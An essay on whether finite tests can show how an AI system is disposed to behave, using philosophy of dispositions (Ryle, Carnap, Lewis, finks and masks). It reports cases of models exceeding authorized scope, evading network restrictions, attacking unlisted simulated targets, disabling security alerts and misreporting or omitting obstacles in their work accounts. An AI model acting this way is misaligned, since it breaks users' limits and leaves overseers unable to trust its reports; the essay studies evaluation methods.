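# Can finite tests establish how an AI system is disposed to behave?

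## What a dispositional claim says and what a test observes

Something has a disposition if it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. The fragility of glass and the solubility of salt are dispositions. Many questions about artificial intelligence (AI) systems are also about dispositions, such as whether a system would tell the truth, stop when told to, or refuse to help build a weapon. Developers try to answer these questions mainly by testing, but they can run only finitely many tests, and a claim about a disposition usually covers far more situations than anyone could try. How much the tests can establish is an old problem in philosophy and software engineering, and AI developers now face it whenever they decide whether to release a model.

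OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release on 28 September. It wanted the model to stay within the scope of what its users authorized. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back in internal tests, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model "occasionally" went ahead with a project without asking and sometimes relied on external tools where that was unsafe.

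The same model had become better at finishing hard tasks. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent inside its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression. Before it shelved 6.1, the company had already paused training of its most capable systems because a different model got round its network restrictions on 20 September, as Mint reports. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI's safety document for the release, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's overview, quoted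 in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

### From a glass to a file assistant

A wine glass that sits in a cupboard for a century without breaking is still fragile. Philosophers call the circumstance in which a disposition is expected to show itself the stimulus condition, and the resulting behaviour the manifestation. For the glass, these are roughly a blow and shattering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object does not seem to need any particular actual behaviour to have a disposition, which is why many philosophers have found dispositions mysterious. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts dispositions with colour,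 since nobody can see fragility in the way anyone can see that an apple is red right now.

Words like "fragile" name a disposition without stating its stimulus condition or its manifestation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such dispositions conventional and distinguishes them from canonical ones, such as the disposition to break in response to being struck, whose wording states both. "Safe", "aligned" and "stays within scope" name conventional dispositions, so someone has to specify the stimulus condition and the manifestation before anyone can test for them.

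Take a claim that is easier to spell out. A company sells an assistant that sorts, renames and archives the documents on a user's computer, and the company says that the assistant is disposed never to delete a user's files without permission. The stimulus condition is any situation in which the assistant is working with a user's files and has no permission to delete them. The manifestation, call it M, is that the files stay where they are or at least survive. All the situations that meet the description together make up the condition space, C. The claim then has this form:

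for every condition c in C, the system would do M in c.

Gilbert Ryle and some other philosophers held that a disposition amounts to nothing more than a "would" statement of this kind. On the universal reading, the company's claim is true only if the assistant spares the files in every condition in C. On the proportion reading, it is true if the assistant spares them in a large enough share of those conditions, perhaps 99.999 per cent, and someone must choose that share.

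People often switch between the two readings. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who works on autonomous vehicles and other systems, does so openly in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). He describes "invariant goals", which a system must respect at every moment, such as a self-driving car never colliding with anything. He also asks that systems for safety-critical tasks fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or once in roughly 11,400 years of continuous running. This standard is weaker than "never", but he considers it out of reach for AI components at present.

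The formula also leaves C open, and the strength of the claim depends on what the company includes in it. The claim is modest if C contains only polite requests to tidy a folder on a machine with plenty of free space. It is much stronger if C also includes a full disk, an impatient user, a document that contains the words "delete everything in this folder", and a second AI agent that passes on a deletion order it had no right to give. Some conditions are hard to anticipate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. A company that wants to make an honest claim about its assistant has to decide whether C includes such misreadings. Excluding them makes the claim easier to test but less useful to the customer.

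What the assistant can do is also distinct from what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues treat both as dispositions. In their account, a capability varies with the demands of the task, and a propensity varies with incentives, which include cues such as signs of oversight. Whether the assistant could find and remove a file buried under forty nested folders is a question of capability. The company's claim is about propensity, in this case whether the assistant would remove that file unasked when the disk is full and the user is pressing it to finish. Voudouris and colleagues hold that capability and propensity are conceptually independent. GPT-6.1 Astra is a fair example, since it got better at completing tasks and worse at keeping within its limits.

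### One failure, many passes

A test puts the system into one condition and records what it does there. On the universal reading, the claim is false if the assistant deletes a file without permission in even one condition in C, however many later tests it passes. A pass shows only that the claim holds in the condition tested. A thousand passes in different conditions show that it holds in those thousand, but they don't entail that it holds in all of C unless C contains no others.

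The gap between a disposition and what tests observe matters in practice. Suppose an assistant's only defect is that it deletes files when the disk is more than 98 per cent full and the folder's name contains the word "old". In any test that lacks at least one of these conditions, it behaves exactly like a perfect assistant, so even a million such tests would not distinguish the two.

Refuting a claim is harder in practice than in theory, because someone has to establish that the condition belonged to C and that the behaviour was a failure. Suppose a user writes "clear out my downloads" and the assistant empties the folder. Whether that breaks the company's promise depends on whether the user gave permission, and reasonable people could disagree. Good tests remove this kind of doubt beforehand. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes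 tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released before it shelved 6.1, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In some of its tests, AISI explicitly told the model that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorized environment, and in some of those the model still attacked simulated targets that were not on the list. The claim that GPT-6 Astra never leaves its authorized scope is therefore false if C includes AISI's simulations.

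The asymmetry is reversed for a claim about ability alone, because one success proves the ability, while no number of failures can rule it out. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on recently disclosed weaknesses in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, so it has this ability. It solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets, but it might still solve them under other conditions, such as with more time or better tools.

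The discussion so far has assumed that each condition produces one outcome. But language models usually choose each piece of text at random from a set of weighted options, so the same model can behave differently on two runs of the same test. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's figure covers a set of scenarios, but suppose that 29.2 per cent were the chance of an attack in every run of one fixed scenario, and that the runs were independent. The probability of seeing no attack would be 0.708 in a single run and 0.708¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, across ten runs. If a model instead misbehaved in one run out of a thousand, a tester would see no misbehaviour in ten runs about 99 per cent of the time, and none in a hundred runs about 90 per cent of the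 time.

If behaviour is random, "would do M in c" must be restated as a claim about probability. The strictest claim is that the chance of an unauthorized deletion is zero in every condition in C. One deletion still refutes this claim, but testing every condition once without seeing a deletion would not verify it, because a system can pass a single run whenever its chance of failure is less than one. AISI also recorded a rate of zero for an older model, GPT-5.5, on a smaller set of tests. That rate describes only those runs, and the model's underlying chance of failure could still be above zero.

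All of this assumes that the system stays the same from one test to the next. According to Voudouris and colleagues, measuring a disposition requires holding the system fixed and varying only its circumstances. A new version is a new system. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on deception than its predecessor, so the tests its predecessor passed were a poor guide to its behavior. OpenAI acknowledges more generally that evidence which established confidence in one generation of models may not suffice for the next.

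### The number of possible prompts

Tests that exhausted C would verify the universal reading for a system whose behaviour is not random, and it is natural to ask how far off that is. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 10⁵. The first token of a prompt can be any of these, the second likewise, and so on, so the number of different prompts that are exactly 20 tokens long is

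(10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

Twenty tokens make about one sentence. A laboratory that tested a billion prompts every second would test about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year, and would need about 3 × 10⁸³ years to test every possible twenty-token prompt.

Excluding gibberish from C would remove most of those prompts but leave too many to test. If only ten of the 100,000 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ prompts, and testing them all at a million per second would take around three million years. The prompt is also only one part of a condition. The file assistant's behavior may depend on the names and contents of the files, the tools it has, and everything the user said earlier in the session. With gibberish included, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100,000 tokens.

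These numbers are finite, so exhaustive testing is logically possible, but it will never happen for a system that takes free text as input. OpenAI says in its account of how it measures alignment that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies, meaning evaluations and observations in more constrained settings.

Counting passes and failures does not settle the claim on the proportion reading either. Suppose C is the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, each with a fixed outcome, and the required share is 99.999 per cent. The company's claim is then false only if the assistant fails on more than 10⁹⁵ prompts, so a tester who finds one failure, or a million, has not refuted it. Confirming the claim by direct count would take almost 10¹⁰⁰ passes. Whether test results support or undermine the claim therefore depends on how well the tested prompts represent the rest.

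### What "fully tested" could mean

A company that says it has fully tested its assistant may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

It may mean proof that no condition in C leads to an unauthorized deletion. Passed tests provide this proof only if they cover every condition in C, or if something else known about the assistant lets the company infer its behaviour in the untested conditions from its behaviour in the tested ones. Sifakis observes that engineers trust traditional systems because those systems have provable properties and known limits, whereas the behaviour of AI systems emerges from millions of parameters that nobody wrote down as rules. A tester who makes this inference about an AI system is therefore usually assuming that it holds.

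The company may instead mean that it has high confidence. For this weaker claim, it needs to specify more than companies usually do: how often the assistant may fail before the claim counts as false, how sure the company is that the true failure rate is below that limit, and how it picked the tests. Press reports describe GPT-6.1 Astra's lapses as happening "occasionally", which is too vague to settle any of these points. A million passes on prompts the company chose because they looked easy would not settle them either.

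Or it may mean that the evidence is good enough to act on, which depends on matters outside the tests. A user with nightly backups loses little if the assistant deletes a folder once in ten thousand sessions. A hospital that keeps the only copy of its records on the machine where the assistant works should not accept that rate, even if it has the same test results as the user. OpenAI says it combines evaluation results with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing when making training and deployment decisions.

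OpenAI's record in 2026 fits that description better than it fits a rule that a model must never fail. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had left its authorized scope in AISI's simulations, though AISI ran those tests without the company's standard safeguards. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which omits known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A single failed test would not be enough to show that any of these decisions was wrong. The evidence needed also depends on the decision. A company can withhold a model because of a few lapses without knowing how common they are across C, but to release one it has to rely on some belief about untested conditions.

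## Ryle's conditional analysis and the endless list of conditionals

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known account of what a belief about untested conditions amounts to. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) wrote about people and argued against the picture of the mind as a hidden place where thoughts happen before the body acts on them. On his account, calling someone clever, vain or careful describes what that person can and would do, and the evidence for it is public. He held that minds are, roughly, the topic of "testable hypothetical and semi-hypothetical propositions".

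### Brittle glass and season tickets

Ryle begins with brittle glass. Calling a pane brittle means that it would fly into fragments if someone struck or strained it, or would have done so if anyone ever had. On his view, a thing with a dispositional property need not be in any particular state now, but it is "bound or liable" to be in one when the right condition arises. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis, on which "x is disposed to M when C" means "if C were the case, x would M".

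In *Ryle's Behaviorism*, Place (1999) traces much of Ryle's analysis to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had imagined a people with no words for "hard" and "soft". They instead described what happens in tests, such as how easily a stick bends. Ryle added the if-clause, which states when to expect the behaviour.

*The Concept of Mind* compares a law of nature to a season ticket because the law licenses the same kind of inference every time. Someone who knows that longer pendulums swing more slowly can infer which of any two pendulums is slower by comparing their lengths. A dispositional statement licenses inferences about one particular person or thing. If I know that John Doe knows French, I need no further licence to infer that he understood the French telegram he has just read. Ryle calls such statements "inference-tickets". They do not report events, though events can satisfy them, as Doe's telephoning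 in French satisfies the statement that he knows French.

Ryle thought it a mistake to look for a hidden fact that justifies the inference. He argued that people who believe in hidden processes infer them from our success in predicting behaviour, so those processes can't be what entitles us to predict it. A tester has reason to resist this argument, because the makers of the file assistant want to know whether they are justified in inferring from ten thousand trial sessions how it will behave in the next customer's session. If they call the company's claim a ticket for that inference, they explain what the claim is for, but they still need grounds for making the claim.

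Ryle allowed for imperfect performance. A man can still be said to know French if he fails to respond when asleep, drunk or in a panic, or if he mistranslates a highly technical treatise. He only has to cope "pretty well with the majority of ordinary French-using and French-following tasks". This standard is much closer to the proportion reading of a dispositional claim than to the universal reading, and it leaves the required proportion vague. Ryle considered the vagueness harmless for most purposes, but it would matter in a contractual promise never to delete a customer's files.

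Ryle also distinguished capacities from tendencies. To say that something can happen is, roughly, to deny that it is certain not to happen. To say that a thing tends to do something is to say that it is a good bet that it will. If Fido tends to howl when the moon shines, his neighbours should expect noise, whereas if he merely can howl, they just shouldn't count on silence. A tendency implies the matching capacity but not the other way round, since an assistant that can delete old files may never do so. Place complains that Ryle failed to explain the distinction, and Ryle's account of tendencies does leave open how good the bet must be. But Ryle usefully distinguished charlatans, who pretend to have a skill, from hypocrites, who pretend to have a motive or a habit. A charlatan usually fails as soon as he has to perform, while a hypocrite can pass any test that he recognises as a test.

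### Carnap's reduction sentences

Rudolf Carnap had tackled the same problem in "Testability and Meaning" (1936) without using the word "would". In the logic he worked with, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. That ruins the obvious definition:

x is soluble if and only if (if x is in water, x dissolves).

Carnap's example was a wooden match that he had burnt up the day before and that had never been put in water. The conditional "if the match is put in water, it dissolves" has a false if-clause, so it is true and the match counts as soluble. So does everything else that is never put in water. By the same reasoning, an assistant that never encounters a full disk counts as disposed to spare the files on full disks, and also as disposed to delete them.

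Carnap therefore moved the test condition to the front:

if x is in water, then (x is soluble if and only if x dissolves).

He called this a reduction sentence. It correctly classifies everything in water but leaves everything else undecided. Further reduction sentences, based on other tests for the same property, can settle more cases, but some may always remain undecided.

A company that described its assistant in this way, condition by condition, could report accurately on the sessions it had run, but its description would leave out all the others, which are the ones its customers care about. Ryle's "would" also covers untested conditions, but nobody can check a "would" statement by observation as long as its if-clause stays false.

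### Geach on scandal and magnets

Peter Geach, a logician, attacked Ryle's account in *Mental Acts* (1957). Place, who had himself criticised parts of Ryle's book, goes through Geach's arguments and answers most of them. Geach's first objection was that some ordinary statements about the mind are not conditional. Place dismisses this quickly, since Ryle had already admitted it.

Another argument is Geach's point that no one had an adequate formal logic for unfulfilled conditionals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. He called it "really a scandal" that philosophers saw translating plain statements into these conditionals as progress. Place conceded that logicians were no nearer to a solution forty years later, and replied only that Ryle's explanation of "brittle" still seems to make something clear.

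He conceded too much, because Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 had published formal logics for such conditionals. Very roughly, "if A were the case, B would be" is true if, among the situations where A holds, B holds in those most like the actual one. Their theories leave people to judge which likenesses matter. Whether the assistant would ask before deleting if the disk were full may depend on whether the user in the most similar full-disk situation is patient or frantic. A tester can remove this doubt by specifying the user as well as the disk. Running the test also makes the if-clause true, so the tester can observe what the assistant does instead of evaluating an unfulfilled conditional. Geach's complaint still applies to conditions that nobody ever creates.

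Geach imagined someone telling a physicist not to look for any actual difference between magnetized and unmagnetized iron, and to say only that certain conditionals become true of iron after certain treatment. He wrote that the physicist would be "merely impatient". Ryle had used brittleness to explain why a glass broke, and Geach compared this to a joke in Molière, in which a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power".

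Place's answer to the Molière comparison is convincing. The doctor's remark is absurd because he explains a general tendency of opium by giving the tendency a Latin name. Ryle was explaining why one glass broke on one occasion, and "it was brittle" is informative because the glass might instead have been tough and the blow enormous. Place also denies that Ryle meant his analysis to replace physics. Ryle wanted to say what "brittle" means, and he left it to scientists to find out what makes glass brittle.

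Place also sides with Geach against the idea that some mental dispositions might be "ultimate", with nothing in the person underlying them. Henry Price, a colleague of Ryle's, had suggested this, and the philosopher C. B. Martin told Place that Ryle agreed. In a reply that Place calls "as apt as it is devastating", Geach said that scientists regularly explain differences in behaviour by finding differences that already exist between the things concerned. He added that someone who sees no reason to expect such differences might as well put the success of science down to luck.

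This dispute also matters for AI systems, such as the assistant that deletes files only from "old" folders on a nearly full disk. A strict follower of Price could say that it differs from a flawless assistant only in which conditionals are true of it. Geach would say that the two systems already differ internally before any disk fills up. He is surely right about software, which is why researchers also look for the causal basis of a behaviour inside the system.

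Geach made fun of the inference tickets too. Ryle allowed that rubber can begin to lose its elasticity, and that tickets can be short-term or long-term. Geach said that, on this view, a report that the rubber is losing its elasticity would be about the expiry of a ticket and not about any change in the rubber. Place agrees that this is absurd. He thinks the conditional in a dispositional statement connects one situation with another, such as a blow with a breakage, and that Ryle wrongly treated it as connecting the truth of two sentences.

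### Who said that the list never ends?

Ryle himself observed that the list of conditionals is endless, though people often present this as an objection to him. He calls brittleness and the smoking habit "single-track" dispositions because they show themselves in nearly the same way each time. Hardness shows itself in many ways. A hard object resists deformation, gives out a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it and makes a ball bounce, "and so on indefinitely". Ryle says we would need "an infinite series of different hypothetical propositions" to unpack everything that people convey by calling an animal gregarious. He adds that Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in a thousand different situations, because no single type of reaction would have captured her pride.

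None of the arguments that Place reports from Geach takes this form. The closest, about a gardener who expects rain, shows that each conditional is incomplete, but not that there are infinitely many of them.

Whether the endless list counts against Ryle depends on what he was trying to do. Place reads him as claiming that a conditional can replace a dispositional statement without loss of meaning, and an infinite replacement is awkward for that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* denies that he was trying to give definitions. The philosopher Julia Tanney, whom the blog post *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) quotes with approval, also thinks it wrong to credit him with a programme for analysing mental terms into a series of conditionals. The post goes further and says that for Ryle not even an infinite series could capture intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with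 what he wrote about gregarious animals, although there he was only saying what we would have to do if we wanted to unpack the word completely. Cases in which the test changes or hides the disposition challenge even the weaker claim that a dispositional statement entails some conditional, although Place writes that nobody has seriously challenged it.

Testers can leave the question of Ryle's intentions to historians, because they need the conditionals in any case. The company's promise that its assistant never deletes files without permission is fairly narrow, since it names a single manifestation, the survival of the files. Suppose the company says instead that the assistant is careful with users' files, which is the kind of thing companies do say. The list might begin like this:

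1. If the disk were full and the user wanted space, the assistant would propose files to delete and wait for an answer.
2. If a document contained the words "delete everything in this folder", it would treat them as part of the document.
3. If a new name for one file would overwrite another file, it would choose a different name.
4. If a second AI agent passed on a deletion order, it would check with the user.
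5. If it had already deleted something by mistake, it would say so and try to restore it.

Nothing suggests that the list ends at five conditionals, or even at five hundred. Each has its own stimulus condition, and several have their own manifestation, so a hundred passes on the first are little evidence about the fifth. Ryle remarks that a baker can be described as baking, but nobody describes a grocer as "grocing", because a grocer's work consists of various activities such as selling sugar and weighing tea. Similarly, a tester can record a system asking, refusing, restoring and reporting, but there is no separate act of being "careful" or "aligned" to record.

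Ryle still thought that a "modest assemblage" of varied performances generally settles beyond reasonable doubt whether someone has a skill. To tell whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or skill, he looks at the soldier's later shots, his past record, whether he checks his breathing before he fires, and what advice he gives his neighbour about the wind. Ryle treats belief the same way. A skater may keep insisting that the ice will hold, but he shows his doubts if he keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle.

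This is good advice on choosing tests, since ten different performances can expose more kinds of failure than ten repetitions of one. It also applies to what AI systems report about themselves. If the file assistant says it would always ask first, that is only one more performance, and GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own work show that such an assurance may be weak evidence. But the modest assemblage is enough for the soldier because we know from other marksmen that people who steady their breathing and judge the wind correctly can nearly always shoot. We have much less experience of which behaviours go together in a language model, and a tester who took GPT-6.1 Astra's greater competence as a sign of reliability would have been wrong.

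### The gardener's wants

Ryle described a gardener who, expecting rain, leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Geach objected, as Place reports, that these actions show an expectation of rain only if we already know what the gardener wants. A corrupt servant who wants the garden ruined would act differently on the same belief. Samuel Johnson, doing penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter, may have stood bareheaded waiting for a shower, but nobody unaware of the penance would have recognised from this that he expected rain.

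The list is endless for a second reason, besides the variety of things that a careful assistant does. Each conditional needs further clauses about the agent's other states, and each of those states has conditionals of its own. Suppose that a trial session ends with all the files intact. The assistant may reliably check for permission, but it may instead have had no reason to delete anything, or have wrongly classed the delete command as unavailable. A deletion can be just as ambiguous. An assistant that takes "clear out my downloads" as permission to empty the whole disk may still be following a rule never to delete without permission. The difficulty arises for any system whose behaviour depends on stored information and goals together, even if "belief" and "want" are the wrong words for software.

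A company that promises only that the files will survive can ignore why the assistant deletes them, because any deletion breaks the promise. But the reason matters if the company wants to predict what will happen in new conditions, where a different mistake or goal may affect the assistant's behavior.

Place was not impressed by the gardener. Science, he replied, is full of outcomes that depend on two properties at once. By Ohm's law the current through a wire is the voltage across it divided by its resistance,

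I = V / R,

so nobody can predict the current from the voltage alone or from the resistance alone. If that doesn't stop resistance from being a disposition, the gardener's wants don't stop belief from being one.

The reply is sound, but the comparison also shows what the gardener's case lacks. A current of 2 amperes fits 4 volts and 2 ohms, 6 volts and 3 ohms, or any number of other pairs. Suppose an experimenter adds exactly 1 volt and the current rises to 2.5 amperes. The extra volt produced an extra 0.5 amperes, so the resistance is 1 / 0.5 = 2 ohms and the original voltage was 4 volts. Two readings are enough because the experimenter knows the formula and how much she changed the voltage. Nobody has such a formula for gardeners, or a way to increase a gardener's desire by a known amount.

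Roderick Chisholm raised a related objection in *Perceiving* (1957). He argued that a belief can be defined by the behaviour that goes with it only if the definition also mentions other mental states, such as what the person wants, expects or perceives. A definition of belief that mentions wants is circular if wanting is itself defined in terms of belief.

The usual reply to the charge of circularity uses a device that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey invented in 1929 and that Lewis applied to mental terms in the early 1970s. It defines all the terms together, much as one solves simultaneous equations. Take a tiny theory of gardeners: dark clouds tend to make a person believe that it will rain; planting a garden tends to make a person want it to thrive; and a person who has both the belief and the want leaves the watering can in the shed. Then replace the mental words with variables:

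there is a state x and a state y such that dark clouds tend to put a person in x, planting a garden tends to put a person in y, and a person in both x and y leaves the can in the shed.

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. It contains no mental vocabulary, so the analysis is no longer circular. To believe that it will rain is to be in whichever state fills the role of x. Geach's corrupt servant is in state x but not state y, so he behaves differently.

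The device breaks the circle, but it doesn't shorten the list. The Ramsey sentence is exactly as long as the theory it came from, and a real theory of gardeners would need far more than three clauses. The device also gives up part of what Ryle wanted, since it requires actual states inside the person, as Geach's physicist would want, that clouds produce and that help to produce behaviour. This idea grew into functionalism, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is now the most widely accepted position in the philosophy of mind.

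### An infinite list with a finite rule

An endless list of conditionals is not always a problem. For every even number, it is true that if you divided it by two, nothing would be left over. That gives infinitely many conditionals, but we know they are all true without checking each one, because an even number is by definition twice some whole number. One short rule generates the whole list, and a short proof shows that the rule holds. So the number of conditionals in an analysis of "gregarious" or "careful" does not refute the analysis or make the claim that someone has the trait untestable.

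A list of conditionals is a problem for testers when nobody knows a rule for it. Suppose there are twenty levels of disk fullness, and at each level an assistant either always spares the files or always deletes some. If nothing connects one level with another, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of behaviour. If the assistant passes tests at ten different levels, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns remain. Only one of these is free of deletions, and at any given untested level the assistant deletes files in exactly half of them. The ten passes therefore give the tester no evidence about the other ten levels.

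Now suppose the tester knows that an assistant that deletes files at one level also deletes them at every fuller level. Then only 21 patterns are possible, and a single pass at the fullest level rules out all of them except the one in which the assistant never deletes files. All the extra information comes from the rule, which the ten passes could not have established because they also fit many patterns that break it.

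A rule that fits the tests so far is easy to find, but it may fail the next one. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Other rules, such as "A careful assistant does whatever a careful assistant would do", cover every condition but are safe from counterexamples only because they predict nothing. "The assistant stays within its authorized scope" is better, but someone still has to decide what that scope is in each new case.

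In one sense, every language model has a finite rule behind its list of conditionals. Its parameters, together with the program that runs them, fix what it will write in response to any prompt, or at least the odds of each possible reply. But usually the only way to find out what this rule yields for a new prompt is to run the model on that prompt, which is another test. Testers need a shorter rule that they can reason about, such as a response function that gives the chance of a deletion based on how full the disk is and how the request is worded. They also need grounds for trusting that shorter rule in conditions they have not tried.

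## When the test itself changes or hides the disposition

A tester could check every conditional on the list and still misjudge the disposition, because the test may alter the system, or something nearby may interfere with the result. Philosophers raised such cases as objections to Ryle's simple conditional analysis, on which x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case.

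### A wire, a packed glass and a styrofoam dish

C. B. Martin published the first of these objections in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire connected to an "electro-fink", a machine that detects an approaching conductor and instantly makes the wire live. A tester who touches the wire sees a current and concludes that the wire was already live, though it was dead until she tested it. The machine can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. The tester then sees no current and concludes that the wire is harmless, which is a dangerous mistake if someone later disconnects the machine. Repeating the test a thousand times would give her the same result. Philosophers use the word "fink" for anything that changes a disposition at the moment something triggers it.

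In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) considered the objection that no machine acts instantly. If there is any delay, the live wire conducts for a moment before it goes dead, so the conditional seems true after all. Lewis answered that many manifestations take time. Electrocution requires a certain power for a certain period, so a machine can prevent it by cutting the current partway through, as an ordinary fast circuit-breaker does.

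Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different kind of interference. A glass wrapped in packing material still seems fragile, but it would not break if someone struck the parcel. The packing doesn't change the glass, but it blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Johnston called anything that does this a mask. A tester who strikes the parcel and hears nothing break may conclude that the glass is tough. Bird's example was a pile of uranium that would start a chain reaction if a safety mechanism did not stop it. He concluded that "a causal chain can always be interfered with" (quoted in Schrenk 2010, *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*).

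The safeguards that developers put around AI models can mask the models' dispositions. If a filter blocks the file assistant's delete commands, the assistant passes every test while still being disposed to issue them. AISI avoided this problem by testing GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, although such tests provide less evidence about the product customers use.

In the third case, which Lewis credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when something hits it. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. A tester who hits the dish and later finds the pieces will conclude that it was fragile. The Hater is a mimic, since he makes a dish that isn't fragile break as if it were. A backup program could do the same for the file assistant by restoring whatever the assistant deletes. A tester who compares the folders before and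 after each session would find every file in place and record a pass, but one who read the command log would see the deletions.

So "for every condition c in C, the system would do M in c" can be true of a system that lacks the disposition to do M. This may not matter to someone who will always run the assistant with the same backup program, but the results are a poor guide for a customer who installs it on a machine without one.

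### Two ways to save the conditional

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that these cases refute the simple analysis. On their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without packing, and the conditional for that disposition is true. Choi likewise accepts that the dish is disposed to break when struck as long as the Hater is within earshot.

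The proposal implies that two internally identical wires from the same roll can differ in whether they are live just because one is attached to a machine. Most people would say that packing protects a fragile glass, and would find it odd to say that the glass stops being fragile inside the box. It is also hard to list everything that might interfere. If we widen "without packing" to "without anything that would prevent breaking", the claim becomes the empty statement that the glass would break unless it didn't. A company's promise of good behaviour "under normal conditions" risks becoming empty in the same way. Still, the proposal usefully requires testers to record the surroundings in which they got their results.

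Lewis thought that a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself, given the laws of nature. He imagined a sorcerer who is fond of one particular glass. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but if anything ever strikes it he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough. The glass would not break, yet it is an exact duplicate of the other fragile glasses from the same production line, so Lewis held that it must be fragile too. His reformed analysis, slightly simplified, is:

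x is disposed to M when C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C were the case and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M.

B is the causal basis of the disposition. The sorcerer's glass has the same structure as its duplicates and would break if it were struck and kept that structure, so it counts as fragile. Lewis's full version also requires B to include all of the object's own properties that help cause the response. Otherwise a glass with half of the necessary structure would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

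The analysis has to hold fixed the right property of the object during the test and let others change. It cannot hold everything inside the object fixed because, as Lewis pointed out, a glass whose interior stayed exactly the same under a blow could not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. The analysis is hard to apply from outside because a tester who has only a record of behaviour does not know which property to hold fixed.

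The analysis also doesn't solve the problem of masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break when struck. Lewis suspected that the dispute over masks was mostly about book-keeping. We can say that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and that an antidote masks this disposition, or that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if Lewis uses the second way of speaking to deny that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck, he has to explain why its unpacked duplicate has that disposition. He had used duplicates in his own argument against the simple analysis.

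He answered the Hater by saying that fragile things must break by a "direct and standard process", but he did not think every disposition works this way. HIV kills by disabling the body's defences against other infections, and we still call it lethal. So for each dispositional word, someone has to decide which ways of producing the outcome count. The file assistant might never issue a delete command but change a setting that causes another program to empty the folder. The company should decide in advance whether that breaks its promise.

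### The block with one weak corner

Both repairs still tie each disposition to a single conditional. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argued that this is a mistake even when nothing interferes. They considered "getting specific", which replaces "would break if dropped" with something like "would break if dropped on Earth from one metre onto a surface of a stated hardness". They then described a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. It withstands heavy blows, but if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and force, a chain reaction breaks it.

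The specific drop in the conditional might be exactly the one that breaks the block. Then the conditional is true and the block counts as fragile, which is absurd. A crystal glass can have the reverse peculiarity and break in every kind of fall except one. Nobody would call it sturdy on the strength of that one fall. Manley and Wasserman proposed instead that

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases,

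where a C-case is a specific way for C to come about, and the context helps to settle which proportion is suitable.

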